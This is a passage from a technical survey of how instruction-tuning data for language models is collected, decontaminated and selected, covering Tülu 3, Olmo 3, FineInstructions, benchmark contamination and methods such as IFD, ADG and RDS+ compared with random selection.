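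Alpaca's developers generated their instructions in the same way but took the responses from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). When Wang and colleagues used text-davinci-003 to rewrite all the responses in their own data, the tuned GPT-3 did 10% better in human grading. But this leaves the unsuitable inputs in place, and even a perfect teacher model can at best point out what is wrong with them.

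Generated instruction sets also cover rare requests poorly, because a model mostly produces the kinds of instructions that are common in its pretraining text. Wang and colleagues expected their method to be weak on unusual and creative instructions. Adding generated instructions beyond the first 16,000 did little to improve performance on the 252 practical instructions.

To reduce this repetitiveness, Lambert and colleagues used about 250,000 short descriptions of people, called personas. They asked GPT-4o to write, for instance, a programming problem from the point of view of a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. The personas vary the subjects of the problems, but each problem still depends on a model's prediction of what such a person would ask.

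### Collecting conversations

Chat logs contain requests from real users and are inexpensive to collect because they already include responses. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Lambert and colleagues used WildChat instead, because the ShareGPT users had never agreed to have their conversations released or used in training. They also removed the ShareGPT portion of another collection and rejected a third data set whose prompts drew on ShareGPT, so material from a doubtful source can end up in data sets with other names.

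Even when users consent to the use of their chats, they may have pasted in private letters or other people's data, and the company behind the chatbot may restrict training on its outputs.

Logs also overrepresent what the users of one chatbot wanted. Ettinger and colleagues sorted WildChat's prompts by topic and removed or reduced those that did not suit their model, such as requests for images and the many simple greetings. For preference training, they capped WildChat at 35% of the prompts.

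### Deriving instructions from documents

Web pages already contain answers to many questions, so a developer can start from an answer and look for a matching instruction. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write instructions for existing web texts. They then had the same model pick the best pairs of instructions and texts, and trained a stronger model on them.

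*FineInstructions*, from January 2026, applies this idea to whole pretraining collections, but takes the instructions from real questions:

1. The researchers collected about 21.5 million questions and requests from 20 sources, including search engines, forums and chat logs. They removed harmful ones and ones that overlapped with common tests.
2. A small model replaced the specific details with blanks. A question about two particular countries might become "Compare and contrast [entity A] and [entity B]". This gave about 18 million templates, each with a description of the kind of document that could fill it.
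3. A search model matched each document with six templates.
4. Another small model filled in the blanks and put together an answer, at least 80% of which had to come word for word from the document.
5. A judge model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs with at least 4 stayed in.

A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the training examples for small models with one and three billion parameters, which then generated most of the pairs. To copy a passage, a small model writes only the passage's first and last words, and software inserts the rest. These savings in computation make it practical to generate a billion pairs.

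The resulting instructions are only partly realistic. About half come from templates based on GooAQ, a collection of search questions, 27% from questions on Reddit, and about 15% from the chat logs LMSys Chat and WildChat. A document must also contain the answer, which rules out many everyday requests, such as rewriting the user's own email. Complex templates were hard to match and fill, and even on the largest collection the researchers used less than a quarter of their templates.

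A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens of FineInstructions data scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of questions from existing tests. A model of the same size trained on as many tokens of ordinary documents scored 24.0%, but this comparison favors FineInstructions because the second model had no instruction tuning. A third such model, trained on question-answer pairs from an earlier method, is a fairer comparison and scored 27.1%. Neither comparison shows how well the data would work for tuning a finished base model.

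### From target skills to a finished set

Modern instruction sets combine all these methods except, usually, the last. Lambert and colleagues documented the whole process for Tülu 3:

1. **Skills and tests.** They chose seven skills to improve: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, following precise instructions, general chat and safety. They picked tests for each skill and kept a second group of tests aside until the end. Safety had no test in the second group.
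2. **Gaps.** They trained Llama 3.1 on their previous instruction set and looked for skills where it trailed the best models.
3. **Prompts.** They reviewed public data sets one by one, checked their licenses, and generated about 285,000 new prompts with personas. The total came to 23,327,961.
4. **Responses.** They kept responses by people and by leading models. GPT-4o wrote most of the missing ones and replaced those by weaker models.
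5. **Mixing.** They found the best mixture for each skill separately, combined the mixtures, and adjusted the result.
6. **Test questions.** They removed training data that overlapped with the tests, which lowered the scores slightly.

The final set had 939,344 examples, down from 23 million. Most of the reduction came from cutting a single collection of math problems, OpenMathInstruct 2, which made up 94% of the original prompts. The final set kept 50,000 of those and about two thirds of the prompts from all the other sources combined.

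They then removed one part of the data at a time and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with SFT:

| Data removed | Test that fell most | Full set | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| Persona data | IFEval | 72.8 | 53.6 |
| Math | GSM8K | 76.2 | 64.1 |
| Safety | Average of six safety tests | 93.1 | 74.7 |

Each part mainly improves scores on the test for the skill it targets. The persona prompts for precise instructions cover the same kinds of constraint as IFEval, so the 19-point gain is weak evidence of how well the model follows other constraints, such as IFBench's. A developer who chooses data to match a list of tests will cover those tests well, but will cover users' requests only as far as the tests resemble them.

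Ettinger and colleagues extended this recipe to 2,152,112 prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct. They tripled the share of WildChat's prompts they used, for a total of 302,406, and added 227,579 examples of using software tools and about 470,000 logic puzzles and other reasoning problems. They also replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

### Test questions in the training data

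A model that has trained on a test's questions can score well without being able to answer new ones. Lambert and colleagues looked for runs of eight tokens that a test question shares with a training prompt. If such runs covered more than half of a test question, they counted it as overlapping. Several popular data sets had a serious problem:

| Training data | Test | Overlapping test questions |
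|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| LMSys Chat | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| Daring-Anteater | MATH | 30.7% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| OpenAssistant 2 | AlpacaEval | 18.3% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% |

Test questions appear in data from models, volunteers and chatbot users, so none of these methods reliably keeps them out. Real conversations are especially likely to contain them, probably because people use test questions to try out a new chatbot.

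This check catches a math problem reused with different numbers but misses paraphrases. Lambert and colleagues also tried comparing meanings but could not reliably tell a reworded test question from a different question on a similar topic.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such hidden duplicates in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. A search model found the training texts closest to each test question, and language models judged whether solving one would be enough to solve the other. For example, one problem in the programming test MBPP is to flatten a nested list, and a training text contained a function that does this with a different method and different variable names.

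By this criterion, every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming. The best standard filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

The 100% figure is less alarming than it seems, partly because flattening a list is a common exercise that any good collection of programs will include. The first judge model also mislabeled up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. With up to 500 candidates per problem, these errors alone could give nearly every problem a false duplicate, so the result depends on how many of them a second, stronger judge removed.

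The training experiments are more convincing. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Training on texts that were similar but not duplicates made almost no difference. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 examples, roughly the rate they estimated for real data, accuracy on the half left out of training still rose by 10 to 11 points.

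That shows contamination can raise scores, but not how much it has raised Olmo 3's. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the researchers had to generate them. They also wanted to show that the gains don't carry over to related tests, but the result for MuSR is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test they used.

Filtering can miss even exact copies of test questions. The developers of Olmo 3 Instruct filtered their data, but its reinforcement learning data still contained at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles on which they reported scores. They have since corrected the error.

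### Languages other than English

Most instruction data is in English. In Tülu 3's set, the multilingual collection Aya supplied 100,000 examples, or 11%. Olmo 3 Instruct's set has almost exactly as many Aya examples, but it is more than twice as large, so their share fell to 4.6%.

The way developers choose their data gives them little reason to add more data in other languages. When Ettinger and colleagues tested each source separately, adding Aya raised the average score from 29.0 to 29.1 for the Instruct data and from 39.2 to 41.9 for the data with long reasoning. The tests were all in English, so they didn't measure whether the model improved in any other language.

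Training in English helps a multilingual model in other languages, but Singaravelu and colleagues cite research finding that examples in the language itself work better. They built a set of 24,795 examples for teaching traditional Indian knowledge in English, Hindi, Sanskrit, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. An existing collection, Bactrian-X, covers 52 languages including Hindi, but they found that it has very little in the other Indian languages and no lessons.

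Before filtering, 67% of the generated step-by-step demonstrations of Vedic mathematics, a system of mental arithmetic, contained errors, mostly in carrying digits and in the order of the steps. One Vedic method multiplies numbers just below a power of ten by using their distances from it. For 88 × 87, the distances from 100 are 12 and 13. Subtracting 13 from 88 gives 75, and 12 × 13 gives 156. The 1 in 156 carries over to turn 75 into 76, and the remaining 56 supplies the last two digits, giving 7,656. Writing 156 after 75 without carrying would give 75,156.

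A calculator can catch that mistake, but it can't check whether an explanation follows the traditional method. Singaravelu and colleagues left that check to a model with seven billion parameters, which may be weak in the subject. The error rate is partly due to how unusual the subject is, so it would probably be lower for everyday requests in Hindi.

Cleaning can also remove more data from other languages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model whose developers filtered each source to remove examples that overlapped with test questions. One multilingual source lost 60,367 of its 346,751 examples, or 17.4%, and most of these were false alarms. Another source lost only 0.02%.

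### What better teachers have made cheaper

Acceptable responses are now cheap to produce. In 2022, 42% of GPT-3's responses in the Self-Instruct sample were wrong or unacceptable, but developers can now have a far better model rewrite them all. Training is also cheap. Tülu 3's SFT stage took 192 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3,200 for the 70-billion-parameter one, or about $400 and $6,400 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume.

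Checking responses has become easy when a program can do it. For Olmo 3's long-reasoning data, a model wrote up to 16 solutions to each of many programming problems, and the developers kept those that passed tests. Other programs checked whether responses met constraints on length or format. But GPT-4.1 wrote the programming tests, and a faulty test can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one.

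No program can check the answers to most of the requests in WildChat. DeepSeek-R1 generated the responses to these prompts, and general filters removed those with problems such as endless repetition or unfinished reasoning. A fluent answer containing bad medical or legal advice would pass these filters. Detecting the bad advice still requires an expert or another model, and the other model may make the same error.

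More responses from a strong teacher do not always help. After the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues tried further SFT on reasoning generated by Qwen3 32B, and performance fell. They got better results by using the same responses in preference training, each paired with a worse one from a much smaller model.

Developers also can't learn what users will want by using a better teacher model. Chat logs show what people asked older chatbots, so Olmo 3's developers had to create many of their tool-use examples themselves. To find out whether filtering WildChat by topic had improved the model, they wrote their own test prompts and read the answers.

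## What makes an instruction example good

Even when good responses are easy to produce, developers have to decide which examples to train on. Researchers often argue that quality matters more than quantity, but they use "quality" to mean at least five different properties, and an example can have one without the others.

### Five meanings of quality

Consider two examples built from the same restaurant review, which is 100 tokens long. The labeling example contains the review and asks whether it is positive or negative, and the response is "positive". The writing example has the prompt "Write a positive Yelp review", and the response is the review itself. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, describe examples of both kinds in FLAN's data. With invented probabilities, the two could score as follows:

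| Property | Typical measure | Labeling | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A person or a model checks the response | Correct | Correct |
| Difficulty | Perplexity of the response with the prompt, divided by perplexity without it | 0.001 | 0.80 |
| Length or density | Response tokens divided by prompt tokens | 0.009 | 10 |
| Fit to the model | Average loss per response token (lower is closer) | 0.22 | 2.48 |
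| Usefulness as a demonstration | Drop in the difficulty of a related example | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 with the prompt and 0.001 without it, the perplexities are 1.25 and 1,000, and their ratio is about 0.001. For the writing example, suppose they are 12 and 15. The ratio, called instruction-following difficulty (IFD), is high when the prompt does little to make the response predictable. By this measure the writing example is much harder, although almost anyone can write a positive review. (The Task-Specificity Score makes a similar comparison, but with alternative instructions instead of none.)

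For the last row, a researcher puts each example in the prompt before a related task, here labeling a film review. The task's IFD falls from 0.40 to 0.25 with the labeling example and to 0.38 with the writing example. If the task were writing a hotel review, the writing example would probably help more.

These properties can conflict. Suppose someone mislabels the review as "negative", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.01 with the prompt and 0.001 without it. The IFD rises to 0.1, about 80 times its earlier value, so a developer who keeps the most difficult examples is more likely to keep the error. Difficulty and fit also conflict, because a response to which the model gives a low probability usually counts as both difficult and a poor fit. Even correctness can matter less than other properties. Self-Instruct's data greatly improved GPT-3, although only 54% of the checked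 examples were fully valid.

### The ratio of response to prompt

Necula and colleagues tested which of four simple measures predict how much a model gains from an example: response ratio, total length, semantic density (how rare the response's tokens are) and alignment (how similar the prompt and response are in meaning). For each measure, they sorted the examples from low to high, split them into three bins with about the same number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin. They did this with two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two data sets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), for a total of 48 runs.

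Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Models trained on the bin with the highest ratios had the lowest perplexity on held-out examples, and their answers got some of the judge's higher scores in all four combinations of model and data set. Alignment also looked promising on Natural Instructions, although its bins differed less in perplexity. On FLAN, however, the middle alignment bin did best.

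The overlap between the two measures may explain this difference. On Natural Instructions, 48.7% of the examples with the highest response ratios were also in the highest alignment bin. On FLAN, 49.2% were in the middle alignment bin. When Necula and colleagues removed the examples with the highest response ratios from FLAN and sorted the rest by alignment again, the middle bin lost its advantage. When they instead removed the examples with the highest alignment and sorted by response ratio, the results hardly changed.

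Datasets with the same number of tokens can still provide different amounts of training signal, however, because the model learns mainly from the answers. In the high-ratio bin for FLAN, the median prompt has 44 tokens and the median answer has 24.5. In the other two bins, the median prompt has 113.5 tokens and the median answer has 3. Judging by these medians, answers make up about 36% of the tokens in the high-ratio bin and less than 3% in the others. Much of the high-ratio bin's apparent quality may come from having more answer text to learn from.

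The ratio also depends on the task. Low-ratio examples often call for a label or an option letter, while high-ratio ones call for a story, a question or a rewritten sentence, so the result does not show that a longer answer to the same request is better. Each run used one random seed and a tenth of the data. The evidence comes mostly from perplexity, because the judge's scores for the three bins overlapped heavily.

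### Examples that help with other examples

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, select examples by their usefulness as demonstrations. For each candidate, they proceed as follows:

1. They find the 32 examples with the most similar instructions and divide them into five groups.
2. From each group, they take the example that a scoring model rates as most complex. These five are the probes.
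3. They measure how much the candidate lowers the IFD of each probe when it comes first in the prompt.
4. They average the five reductions, giving more weight to probes that are less similar to the candidate.

With *a* for the candidate and *B* for the set of probes, the score is

$$\text{wICI}(a) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \frac{1 - \cos(a, b)}{2}\,\big[\text{IFD}(b) - \text{IFD}(b \mid a)\big]$$

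The cosine measures the similarity between the two instructions. Han and Huang then pick candidates from the highest score down, skipping any too similar to one already picked.

One study selected 10% of the examples in Alpaca-GPT4 and 10% of those in WizardLM, then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on each selection. In all four combinations of model and dataset, a judge preferred the answers of the model trained on the selected examples to those of the model trained on the full dataset. The models trained on selected examples also did better on most tests of knowledge, such as MMLU. On IFEval, however, the models trained on the full datasets scored higher every time, by about 2 to 6.5 points.

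Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on having enough varied data than other abilities do. That fits the evidence on coverage, but the models trained on all the data also received about ten times as many updates as those trained on a selected 10%, because every model went through its data three times. The main experiments also don't include a model trained on a random 10%, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the selection and how much from training on less data.

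The experiments also show that difficulty is a poor guide to usefulness. About 10% of the examples in the most difficult tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 were also in the most useful tenth, which is what chance would produce. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.39 across all of Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 for WizardLM. Both correlations are weakly positive, although the relationship is described as negative in the abstract.

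### Instructions that produce different answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, look at the model's own answers instead of the response in the data. In their method, Answer Divergence-Guided Selection (ADG), the model answers each instruction five times at a high temperature, which makes its choices more random. The average activations for each answer give a list of numbers, or vector, which they scale to length 1. They then calculate two quantities:

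$$D = 1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2 \qquad I = 1 - \frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_5}$$

Here μ is the average of the five vectors, so *D* is zero when all the answers are the same and grows as they spread out. The γ values measure how much the answers vary in each of several independent directions, with γ₁ the largest. *I* is zero when all the variation lies along one line, and higher when it lies in many directions. The final score is 0.6 *D* + 0.4 *I*.

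Suppose three of the five answers share one vector and the other two share another at a right angle to it. Then *D* is 0.48, but *I* is zero because two points always lie on a line, so the score is about 0.29. If all five vectors are at right angles to one another, *D* is 0.8, *I* is 0.75 and the score is 0.78. An instruction that the model answers in many different ways therefore scores higher than one that it answers sometimes with yes and sometimes with no. To keep the selection broad, Li and colleagues sort the instructions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and take the highest-scoring ones from each.

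They selected 10,000 examples from each of three data sets. The scores are averages over tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming, from five training runs each:

| Model and data set | All data | Random 10,000 | Best other method | ADG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, WizardLM | 49.6 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, CoT | 40.2 | 38.7 | 44.3 | 45.1 |
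| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WizardLM | 63.3 | 64.7 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoT | 59.4 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 62.7 |

ADG came first in all six rows. But both models had already been instruction-tuned, and further training on older data can make such a model worse. For Qwen, even 10,000 randomly chosen examples did better than the full set. The table doesn't include the models' scores before this training, so it can't show whether they learned more from ADG's examples or were damaged less by them.

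The method is also sensitive to its settings. With Llama 3 and Alpaca-GPT4, it scored 50.9 with 1,000 clusters, but only 46.2 with 500 and 45.9 with 2,000, about the same as random selection. Using *D* or *I* alone gave scores below 44. But Li and colleagues used 1,000 clusters for every data set, and ADG still scored highest on the other two. The ranking itself is also informative, since training on the 10,000 examples ranked lowest gave only 37.9.

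ADG doesn't use the response in the training data, so it can select an example whose response is wrong or whose instruction is so vague that answers to it naturally differ.

### Long answers and training settings

Earlier methods judged the training responses directly. AlpaGasus (2023) used ChatGPT to score Alpaca's examples and kept those above a threshold, according to *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024). In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a much simpler method, picking the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the most tokens. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) reports that models trained on these examples outperformed models trained on AlpaGasus' selection, on all of Alpaca or on LIMA.

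Choosing long examples may have worked partly because judge models favor long answers. A thousand long examples also contain more text than a thousand average ones, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of training data.

The result against LIMA also depends on the training settings. Moon and colleagues found that researchers who trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples had gone through the data 3 to 15 times, with 8 to 128 examples per update. Some models therefore received about 23 updates and others 375. Moon and colleagues trained the model on each data set with 16 combinations of settings. Models trained on the longest Alpaca examples did better on all three tests with five combinations, and those trained on LIMA did better on all three with two.

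Changing the training settings could matter more than changing the data. Of two models trained on LIMA with different settings, the judge preferred one in 146 of 180 comparisons and the other in 27. The best settings included 15 passes through the data, while most earlier studies had used three. With those settings, the longest Alpaca examples arguably beat LIMA, as Zhao and colleagues had reported.

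### Why random selection is hard to beat

Many selection methods did well on small data sets from a single source. Xia and colleagues tested six of them on OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and on about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each method selected 10,000 examples, and they compared the results with five random draws of the same size:

| Base model and data | All data | Five random draws | Best of six methods | Longest in each cluster |
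|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 59.7 | 57.0–59.3 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 57.2 | 51.6–54.0 | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 61.7 | 58.5–59.6 | 60.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 54.6 | 52.8–54.4 | 54.6 | 55.5 |

The best method beat the best random draw by less than a point in every row but one, where it scored lower. A developer would not know in advance which of the six methods would score highest. Xia and colleagues report that no method was significantly better than random selection, but their statistical test seems to pool scores from very different benchmarks, so it would probably miss an advantage of one or two points.

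Choosing the longest examples from each cluster helped Llama 3 clearly but not Qwen2. Clustering also helped when Xia and colleagues selected examples by loss. Llama 3 scored 47.6 with the highest-loss examples from the whole of OpenHermes and 52.5 with the highest-loss examples from each cluster. Without clusters, the method had picked too many examples of the same kind, mainly simple requests with long answers.

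Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested this explanation in November 2026. They compared five measures of difficulty with random selection on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and random selection was often the best. To measure coverage, they divided the full data into clusters and compared *P*, the share of the full data in each cluster, with *Q*, the share of the selected data:

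$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and the result is zero when *P* and *Q* are equal. The result is about 0.22 if the full data fall equally into two clusters and the selection comes from only one. Random selection always had the lowest distances. The correlation between distance and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90, so selections that resembled the full data tended to give more accurate models.

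Those correlations probably exaggerate the effect of coverage, because they combine selections of 1% to 75% of the data. A larger selection resembles the full data more closely and also gives the model more to learn from. A more direct test was to select one random example from each cluster. On the multiple-choice sets, this did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which cover many subjects, it beat all the other methods in 10 of 15 comparisons. With 5% of the data, however, random selection led to a higher programming score, 36.5 to 31.8.

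### Selecting for a known test

Random selection does less well when the developer knows which tasks matter. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected from 5.8 million examples, most of them from FLAN and OpenOrca. Their best method, RDS+, starts with a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions and answers for each target test. It uses the base model's activations to turn these samples and all the training examples into vectors, then takes the training examples closest to each sample in turn.

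They used each method to choose 326,000 examples and trained Llama-2-7B on them:

| Selection | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.0 | 33.9 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 21.8 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 10.5 | 5.6 | 36.6 |
| Highest IFD | 21.8 | 57.4 | 35.7 |
| Tülu 2, chosen by people | 22.7 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| RDS+, samples from the target tests | 35.2 | 45.6 | 50.9 |

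Balancing the sources added three points without using any measure of quality, because a simple random draw from this collection is mostly FLAN and OpenOrca. Selecting by IFD gave the best AlpacaEval score in the table but the worst average, so how a selection method ranks depends on the test.

RDS+ used information that random selection did not. Its success shows that examples similar to a test help on that test, but not that they are better examples in general. The size of the collection also mattered. When Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for one test at a time, RDS+ scored 46.4 when choosing from 200,000 examples and 50.5 when choosing from all 5.8 million. The perplexity methods and IFD did worse with the larger collection, perhaps because it contained more strange or faulty examples with extreme scores.

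### A stronger teacher can give less useful responses

Developers who generate responses have to choose a teacher model as well as the examples. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions. They then trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on the responses and tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another test of open requests scored by a judge model.

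Larger teachers often gave worse results than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was better than the 405-billion-parameter version. In a further experiment with mixed instructions, the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 14.9 with responses from Gemma 2 9B and 5.7 with responses from GPT-4. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was one of the two best teachers overall.

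Xu and colleagues compare a large teacher model to a college textbook, which may be excellent but of little use to a child in primary school. The training loss may explain why. A response from a model similar to the student consists mostly of tokens to which the student already assigns fairly high probability, so training has to change the probabilities of only the few that matter. A more advanced response may skip steps or use facts the student lacks, so the student may copy only its wording and tone.

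To account for this, Xu and colleagues combine the reward *r* that a reward model gives the responses with the student's average loss *L* on them before training:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + 3L}$$

A teacher with a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0 scores 2.5. A teacher with a reward of 9 but a loss of 0.8 scores about 2.65, so it would be the better choice.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. CAR's ranking of the teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with their actual success, but the reward alone reached 0.87. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 72B also did well as teachers for all five students, whereas the best teacher should differ between students if similarity to the student were the main factor. The best support for the explanation is that Gemma 2 2B learned most from its own instruction-tuned version.

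The judges' preferences may explain part of the result, since GPT-4's responses were shorter than those of the other teachers. The study also did not test mathematics or long reasoning, where correctness and completeness matter more than style. In the experiments on reasoning, students learned a great deal from much stronger teachers but got worse when trained on short, low-quality solutions.

### What "quality over quantity" means

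Han and Huang state the goal of data selection as

$$Q^{*} = \arg\min_{Q \subseteq D,\; |Q| = k} L(\theta_Q;\, D_{\text{test}})$$

Here *D* is the available data, *k* is the number of examples the developer can use, and θ_*Q* is the model's weights after training on the selection *Q*. Quality beats quantity if training on the best selection of *k* examples gives a lower test loss than training on all of *D*. This claim is well defined only for a specific model, *k* and test.

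The formula scores a whole selection, so the value of one example depends on the others. A request to translate a menu may be valuable in a set without translations but nearly worthless in a set that already has a thousand. Methods that rank each example separately don't account for this, which is why adding clustering often improves them.

The best selection method can depend on how many examples are selected. In Pandia and colleagues' experiment with Tülu 3, selecting by one measure of difficulty gave a score of 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard with 1% of the data and 49.7 with 5%, the highest of any method at that size. A developer also has to count the computation that selection uses. RDS+ runs the base model on every available example, and Ivison and colleagues found that this became worthwhile only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more. For smaller selections, a developer could do as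 well or better by using the same computation to train on more randomly chosen examples.

Quality beat quantity when the selections were large. Training on 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+ matched training on all 5.8 million, and training on more than a million chosen examples did better. These selections are hundreds of times larger than LIMA's dataset, so the results do not support the idea that a thousand good examples are enough for a general assistant.

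The claim fails most clearly when the test differs from what the model will have to do. Ivison and colleagues also used RDS+ to select 939,000 examples from the data considered for Tülu 3. When they guided the selection with prompts from Arena-Hard instead of samples from the target tests, the AlpacaEval score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 80.2 to 84.5. But its score on TydiQA, which has questions in many languages, fell from 72.1 to 49.4, and its average over seven tests fell from 76.1 to 67.3, below the 74.6 achieved with a simple random selection.
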